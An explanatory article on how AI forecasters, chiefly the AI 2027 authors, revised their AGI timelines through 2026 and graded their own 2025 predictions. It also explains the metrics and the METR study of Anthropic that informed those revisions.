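# How AI forecasting groups have revised their AGI timelines and graded their own forecasts

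## What is a timeline revision, and what can make one happen?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, or of how likely it is to arrive by a given year. A timeline revision is a published change to that forecast, either a new date or a new probability for the same date.

Forecasters define AGI differently, so a date means little without its definition. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, asked when a system could pass a Turing test with an adversarial judge, competing against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts. The AI Futures Project, a research group, asks about Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other people mean events rather than abilities. The blogger thezvi lists several in *Quickly, There's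 No Time*, including when AI has taken over AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### Who publishes the dates

The AI Futures Project is a seven-person nonprofit funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In April 2025, he and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. It was the long-promised sequel to a scenario he wrote in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each publish their own forecast dates, which have often been years apart.

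Anyone can sign up for Metaculus and enter a probability, but users don't trade on outcomes as they would in a prediction market, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site's headline figure, the Community Prediction, is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

Samotsvety is a closed team whose members earned their places through strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight of them contributed to its AGI forecast.

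Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI and models its progress. It has reviewed ten forecasts by other people and asked its own staff how much they trusted each one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts the Forecasting Research Institute among the leaders in the study of forecasting. The institute surveys panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The dates it publishes are the panels' forecasts.

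A change of date therefore means something different in each case. Kokotajlo can explain why he changed his mind, but the Metaculus median summarises the forecasts of hundreds of people, many of whom don't give their reasons in the comments.

### What a forecast looks like

Some forecasters give the probability of AGI by a certain date, and others give the date when that probability reaches a certain level. Both can be read from the same curve of probability over time. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI by comparison with quantities in nature, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, which is the median date.

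Either form summarizes a full distribution, which spreads 100 percentage points over all the years in which AGI might come, plus the possibility that it never does. AGI distributions are usually skewed to the right, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Total by the end of the period |
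|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 14% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 9% | 61% |
| 2031 | 7% | 68% |
| 2032 | 5% | 73% |
| 2033–2035 | 9% | 82% |
| 2036–2050 | 11% | 93% |
| Later or never | 7% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2029, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. Someone who holds this forecast can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 73% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it.

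If the forecaster then becomes slightly more doubtful and moves five percentage points of probability from 2029 to the years after 2035, the mode stays at 2027 and the median moves into 2030. A journalist who compares the old mode with the new median will report a three-year delay, although the median moved by only about six months.

Several newspapers made this kind of mistake. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the group's old modal year with a different statistic from its new model. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

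The statistic in question was the date a forecasting model gives when its builders set every uncertain input to its own median value and run it once. That date is neither the mode nor the median of the model's forecast. To find the median, the builders would run the model thousands of times with random draws for each input and take the median of the resulting dates. The two methods sometimes give quite different dates.

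A model's output can also differ from its author's opinion. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's final judgement, corrected for what the model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than his model's, and his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than his model's. He thought the model was too slow after coding automation because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

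Readers who want the whole curve often have to reconstruct it, which adds errors. The writer Holden Karnofsky gave three figures for transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the last two and got 24% by 2030, much more than his 2036 figure would suggest. It warned that its extrapolation would miss important parts of what he believed.

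### Revising a forecast and grading one

A timeline revision changes a forecast of something that has not happened yet. It differs from a self-assessment, which grades a forecast once its outcome is known. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a scoring rule turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. AGI forecasts cannot yet be scored this way because they have no outcome.

Forecasters can check the early years of a distribution as they pass, but this gives little evidence about its accuracy. A forecaster with the invented table above thought 2027 would probably end without AGI, so that outcome would hardly count as a failure. When AGI does arrive, each forecaster will have only one result with which to judge a whole distribution. Until then, forecasters can change their dates at any time without penalty.

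The AI Futures Project has published new forecasts more often than it has graded old ones. Between the end of December 2025 and the start of October 2026, its blog carried three posts with new forecasts and one that graded old predictions, and a further revision followed in November. In the second of the three, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group said it tentatively planned to update every quarter.

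Forecasters can grade only their near-term predictions. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was running at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported. Metaculus has analysed the performance of all the AI-related forecasts on its platform. Exercises like these test how well forecasters predict the next year or two. Whether that skill carries over to AGI is an open question. Epoch AI thought well of Metaculus's general record but called the accuracy of the platform's long-range AI forecasts unclear.

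Grading a forecast can contribute to a revision. In this case, both men had already moved their medians later during 2025, before they published any grades. Observer nonetheless presented the grading and the revision as a single step, in which slow progress in 2025 led the authors to a later date.

### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

With no AGI to score, forecasters watch measurements of the AI that exists, and two of these turn up in revision after revision.

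The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and determines how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

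Forecasters care most about how fast the horizon doubles. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record.

Predicting a date from time horizons also requires an assumption about how long a horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project's model originally used the time horizon to predict the Automated Coder (AC), the milestone at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice of horizon can move the predicted date by more than a year. Suppose the horizon is now five hours. If AC requires a horizon of one working month (160 hours), the horizon must double five times, which takes under two years at 135 days per doubling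 and nearly three at 210. If AC requires a working year (about 2,000 hours), it takes a little over three years at the faster rate and about five at the slower.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these weaknesses huge. They doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to AC, and noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards as AI training scales. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Since an uplift of 1x means no speed-up, they track the doubling of uplift minus one.

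Any one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. To address this, Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models took different tests. Points on the index don't correspond to a natural unit such as hours of work, so forecasters mostly look at how quickly the best score rises.

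Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate describes how fast test scores rose, so turning it into a date for AGI again requires a model.

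### Five reasons a date can change

New evidence about AI is the most obvious reason to revise a timeline. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026, which followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's findings that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. They moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind this revision, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

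A date can also move because the forecaster has rebuilt or repaired the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models published with AI 2027, in significant part because the new model assumed less help from AI in the years before full automation. Most of that shift came from changes in the modelling of AI progress rather than changes in AI itself. Forecasters without a formal model can also move their dates by changing how they reason. Epoch AI attributed much of a Samotsvety revision to a shift away from the outside view, which starts from historical base rates, towards the inside view, which starts from particulars such as computing power and algorithms.

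A forecaster's timeline can change because the question has changed. When Cotra revised her own timeline two years after the biological anchors report, her median was about twelve years earlier than the report's. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI and greater confidence that scaling up existing methods would get there, so only part of the shift reflects a changed view of the technology. The AI Futures Project's graph of Kokotajlo's AGI medians also combines answers to different questions, including a 2020 statement about a "point of no return" and a 2023 estimate for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Changing a forecast's assumptions can move its date too. The November 2026 forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and a forecaster who dropped that assumption would get a later date without having learned anything about what AI can do.

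A group's median forecast can change even if nobody changes their mind. If five forecasters give dates of 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2050, their median is 2035. If two more join with dates of 2028 and 2029, the median becomes 2032. This can happen on Metaculus because anyone may join at any time. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so the median can shift as people who forecast once and leave count for less and those who keep returning count for more. Epoch AI counted 314 forecasters behind the site's AGI date in October 2022, and later forecasters may differ from that group.

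Lastly, the passage of time can itself revise a timeline. A year without AGI is a small piece of evidence that AGI is hard, and it also removes that year from the range of possible dates. If the forecaster with the invented table reached January 2028 without AGI and changed nothing else, the median would move from 2029 to 2031. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, one of those in Epoch AI's review, rests largely on this idea. It treats the effort since the field began, usually dated to 1956, as a series of failed trials, and estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed.

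Revisions seldom have a single cause. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median back by a year. He said the main reason was an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing. He added that the argument probably persuaded him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions.

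## How have the AI 2027 authors changed their dates, and what reasons did they give?

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. In January 2026, after several newspapers misreported their views, they published a history of each of their median forecasts, compiled from old posts, survey answers and Metaculus entries. By AGI they mean TED-AI, although some of the older figures come from answers to a different question.

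### The two series up to January 2026

The table follows the AI Futures Project's published list. The last column marks medians that the authors calculated or recalled afterwards, and medians for events other than AGI.

| Forecaster and date | Median | Reason given | Notes on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | 2070 | None | Reconstructed from a 30% chance of human–machine parity by 2040 |
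| Kokotajlo, early 2020 | 2050 | None | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | 2030 | None | Different event: the "point of no return" |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | 2029 | None | Recalled later |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he joined OpenAI at about this time | Recalled later; he kept this median until January 2025 |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2028 | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument, with the pretraining slowdown behind it | |
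| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt after a conversation about timelines | |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 | |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | December 2030 | None listed | |
| Lifland, 2021 | 2060 | A belief that people in AI and AI safety lean towards short timelines | Recalled later; different event: transformative AI |
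| Lifland, July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU | |
| Lifland, January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress, perhaps also Cotra's revision | Reason recalled later |
| Lifland, mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines | Reason recalled later |
| Lifland, December 2024 | 2032 | An early timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI scored better on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks | |
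| Lifland, April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished models published with AI 2027 | |
| Lifland, July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and "downlift" | |
| Lifland, November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model | |
| Lifland, January 2026 | January 2035 | None listed for the small change | |

The largest changes are the least documented. Kokotajlo's median fell by forty years between 2018 and November 2020, and the list gives no reason for any of it. The 2070 starting point is a guess, because in 2018 he had put a 30% chance on human–machine parity by 2040, which fits a median of 2055 as well as one of 2070, depending on how he would have spread the other 70%. The 2030 figure from November 2020 is for the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome. If he expected that moment to come before AGI, his AGI median was later than 2030 and the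 fall was smaller than it looks.

Lifland gave fuller reasons, including some that have little to do with evidence about AI. In 2021 he discounted the views of people working on AI because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines. By mid-2024 he had brought his own date forward by three years, at least in part because he was spending a lot of time around such people.

Small changes in the table can also come from rounding. The authors plot a year given without a month at its midpoint on their graph, so Lifland's "2035" from November 2025 appears half a year later than the "January 2035" he gave two months afterwards, though he may not have changed his mind.

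### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The argument that led Kokotajlo to revise his forecast in February 2025 starts with an estimate of when AI will master a benchmark of research tasks. It then adds time for the differences between the benchmark and the real job, such as larger codebases and vaguer goals, which gives a later date than the benchmark alone would.

Two months later the AI 2027 authors published two models with their scenario, one using this method and the other extending the trend in time horizons. The models' medians for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply, were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median for this milestone was 2030, because he thought the models might rest on confused reasoning or leave something out, and other ways of estimating the date seemed to him to point later. He then added a year to get his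 AGI median of 2031.

In July he moved that median to 2033, partly because of corrections to the timelines model. The model had come under attack the month before from a blogger who writes as titotal, whose main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all later doublings together take a finite time:

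T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether today's horizon is an hour or a second. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed growth pattern and very little on the measured horizon.

The authors corrected the model but kept the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. A year later, Lifland and colleagues turned to coding uplift, partly because of disagreement over that idea.

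Lifland's other reason in July 2025 was "downlift", meaning that AI slows people down. He was evidently referring to an experiment by METR, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly allowed AI tools on some tasks and forbade them on others. Most of the developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

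This matters for timelines because the authors expect AI to speed up its own development well before it can do all of that work itself. If AI doesn't help programmers in the meantime, development continues at its ordinary pace until full automation, and AGI comes later.

The 19% estimate had a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, and it soon stopped being a good guide to newer tools. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that newly recruited developers took 4% less. METR thought the true speed-up could be much higher, because its new experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI helps most. By then Lifland had moved his median two years further back for a different reason.

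One reason the AI 2027 authors gave for changing their dates was the AI Futures Model, which they published in December 2025. It tracks effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The model uses METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute the Automated Coder (AC) needs. It also simulates how automation speeds up research, which brings later milestones closer. It gave dates several years later than the April models did.

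Lifland moved his forecast from 2033 to 2035 in November because of the model's first results. Kokotajlo had made most of his change by then. He had moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, after talking to Greenblatt, and in November he said only that events were running somewhat behind the scenario. They also used different settings in the model. At the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

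### April 2026: faster coding progress

Three months after publishing the model, both men moved their AC medians earlier by about a year and a half, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project listed these changes to the model's inputs:

- The group switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend.
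- It added results for three newly evaluated models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. They pointed to METR's revised trend, the new models' results and their own further analysis of the older data.
- Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought AC would need, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. He did this because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.
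- The group updated its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up coding, and Kokotajlo slightly adjusted his settings for what happens after AC.

Of the two main changes, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. The other change, a faster doubling time, saves more when more doublings remain. If ten remained, cutting each from 5.5 months to 4 would save fifteen months. These figures are rough, because the full model doesn't assume a constant doubling time. They still suggest that a judgement about a single model accounts for a sizeable part of Kokotajlo's revision. The list of changes doesn't include a lower requirement for Lifland, whose dates moved about as far.

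The authors also mentioned evidence that did not enter the model through these settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Their grading of AI 2027 suggested that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, AC would still arrive in 2028.

The authors also gave a little weight to the views of some researchers at AI companies whom they respected. These researchers expected automated AI research even sooner than the authors did, and kept saying so in private as well as in public. The authors reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must count slightly in its favour that some people there do. They acknowledged that many other researchers had longer timelines.

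### August 2026: uplift and revenue

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. The authors added two ways to estimate when AC will arrive, one based on coding uplift and one based on revenue. Each author chose how much weight to give these and the estimate based on time horizons.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes a constant doubling time, so that

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

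Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028.

All three inputs involve a good deal of judgement. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo used the 1.04x result from METR's follow-up experiment as a rough lower bound for present uplift. The high end came from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, whose average answer was 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and uplift in coding alone would presumably be higher.

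The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend on its capabilities index. He then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true doubling time was longer.

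The date depends heavily on these choices. With a doubling time of three and a half months and Kokotajlo's other two inputs, AC arrives in November 2027. With his five-month doubling time but a present uplift of only 1.2x, it arrives in about May 2029.

The authors were surprised to find that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC, and they took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. Their final forecasts for AC, including one from their colleague Brendan Halstead, were:

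| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their medians earlier by roughly half a year since April. They had also reassessed AI 2027 and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. The three forecasters nearly agreed on how soon AC could come, with 10% dates only five months apart. Their 90% dates were forty years apart, so they disagreed mostly about how long AC might take if current trends failed.

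One change to the model worked in the other direction, making a very fast takeoff (the climb from AGI or fully automated coding to far more capable AI) less likely. Previously, software improvements took effect without a new training run. The August version requires the company to train a model before it benefits from them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The November revision relies more on a single piece of evidence than any earlier revision did. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published their findings on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of that acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

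Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. The list of what it shared, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

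METR's main measurement was a 1.9x acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about two years' progress in one.

This figure depends partly on unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7x Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

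The choice of analysis matters even more. According to Lorica, different ways of treating the benchmarks give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. This applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, so METR warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

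METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

Staff reports are consistent with this. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because making each employee faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In METR's own 2025 experiment, developers had reported that AI sped them up when it was slowing them down.

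METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following year. It said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in its conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and did so heavily, so outsiders can't check much of this. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some disagreements also remained within METR's team.

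Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

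METR had some independence from Anthropic, the company it was studying. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also criticised Anthropic, writing that the company's public August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

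### November 2026: superhuman researchers in 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. All the authors now thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. The authors also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

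The earlier updates led with forecasts for AC, while November's led with SAR, so comparing their headlines is misleading. Kokotajlo's August median for AC was already in 2027, so a reader who missed the change of milestone might think his forecast had not moved. In August, he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In November, he expected it in 2027, as did the others, whose August forecasts had been later than his.

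Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest influence on the change. Their figure of a 1.7x speed-up from AI combines the report's two main estimates, that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. One way to reproduce the figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. If the pace had instead risen 1.3 times or 3 times, the same calculation would give about 1.2x or 2.4x. METR would not have been surprised by either pace, so 1.7x is the middle of a wide range.

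To speed up overall progress by 1.7x, AI has to make staff considerably more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't create more of it. The authors calculated that such a speed-up was five months ahead of the one in the AI 2027 scenario.

They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
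| Extend the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line, using "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
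| Apply a simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress can keep accelerating without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use data from Anthropic, whether METR's estimates, staff reports or the company's own automation figures. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later.

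The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's August model. The authors left its structure and input ranges unchanged, but kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Few did, because the model gave such a speed-up a very low probability. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

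They tried different inputs and changes to the model's structure to find out why it had missed the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but doubted that any would overturn the main result.

The post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", sounds more certain than a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

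### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In August the authors wrote that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. They described the August wording as a clarification, which implies that they had meant their earlier forecasts the same way. But in January they had defined their all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world, so it is unclear whether part of the change in their dates since January came from leaving out slowdowns.

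The condition mattered more by November because a slowdown had become a serious proposal. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. The authors wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they were forecasting what would happen if their advice was not followed.

An unconditional forecast also requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to delay it past 2027, the unconditional chance is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%.

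## How did the AI 2027 authors grade their own scenario?

In February 2026 the AI 2027 authors checked their predictions for 2025 and found that progress was about 65% as fast as they had described. In August they repeated the exercise and got 70–90%. The scenario gives dates for milestones ranging from benchmark scores to superintelligence, so the authors could also use these percentages to revise the dates of events still to come.

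The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the authors' method. They write a detailed scenario with dates, wait, and then check whether events are broadly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

They express this speed as a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction. Suppose a scenario has a company's sales doubling in six months and they actually take nine. The multiplier is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67x. The authors average the multipliers and stretch the calendar accordingly:

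new date = start of scenario + (old date − start of scenario) ÷ multiplier

### The predictions for 2025

The February grading stopped at the end of 2025, so it left out models from early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project said including them probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | Best score 74.5% |
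| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A path leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04x the pace of that path, but 0.66x the pace of the path on the authors' published graph |
| Uplift in AI software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 and rising | Far behind |
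| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

AI 2027's time horizon forecast has two grades because its original graph contained an error. The higher grade compares reality with a typical run of the April 2025 model, and the lower one with the mistaken curve. Readers in 2025 saw only the mistaken curve, which predicted growth about 50% too fast. The forecast for the end of 2026 is even less definite, at about three working weeks in the old model and about a year in the new one. An AI with a four-month horizon would be far ahead of the first figure and behind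 the second.

Grades can change quickly. Lifland put the pace of company valuation at 44% in the February grading, but a few months later he thought it was about on trend. Private companies usually get a new official valuation only when they raise money, so the figure moves in jumps.

Uplift did worst, at 17% of the predicted pace. That figure measures how much uplift grew from the scenario's starting estimate, not how much of the expected help AI gave researchers. When the authors wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up software research. METR's 2025 experiment, in which developers worked more slowly with AI, persuaded them that their starting estimate was too high. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the year, so the grade showed almost no progress. Kokotajlo thinks uplift rose about as fast as he had expected,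 but from a lower level. For this reason, the AI Futures Project suggested that the grade was arguably too harsh. It is still a miss, because the scenario depends on AI giving researchers substantial help by 2027, and uplift has further to rise to reach that level.

### Why the average could be 65% or 84%

The authors' averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%. For the fifteen individual predictions, they calculated a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

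The difference comes largely from computing power, which accounts for seven of the fifteen predictions. If those seven averaged exactly 1x, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53x to produce a mean of 75%. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 0.53x, the overall mean would fall to 0.62x for the same underlying progress in AI.

The authors preferred to average by category so that predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate. Most of their uncertainty about timelines is about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can measure capabilities directly. This is a good reason, because a company can build data centres on schedule and still get disappointing models.

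### Turning the pace into dates

AI 2027, published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding 21 months later, at about the start of 2027. If progress ran at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months would become 32, moving the date to December 2027. At 0.75 times the pace, it would take 28 months, until August 2027.

The month assigned to the milestone matters too. The authors used the start of 2027 in their calculation, but the time-horizon path they graded reaches a superhuman coder in March. At a pace of 0.65x, those two extra months become three. The table gives the arithmetic for several multipliers, rounded to the nearest month.

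| Pace multiplier | If the scenario's milestone is January 2027 | If it is March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58x | April 2028 | August 2028 |
| 0.65x | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.75x | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 0.84x | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 0.90x | March 2027 | June 2027 |

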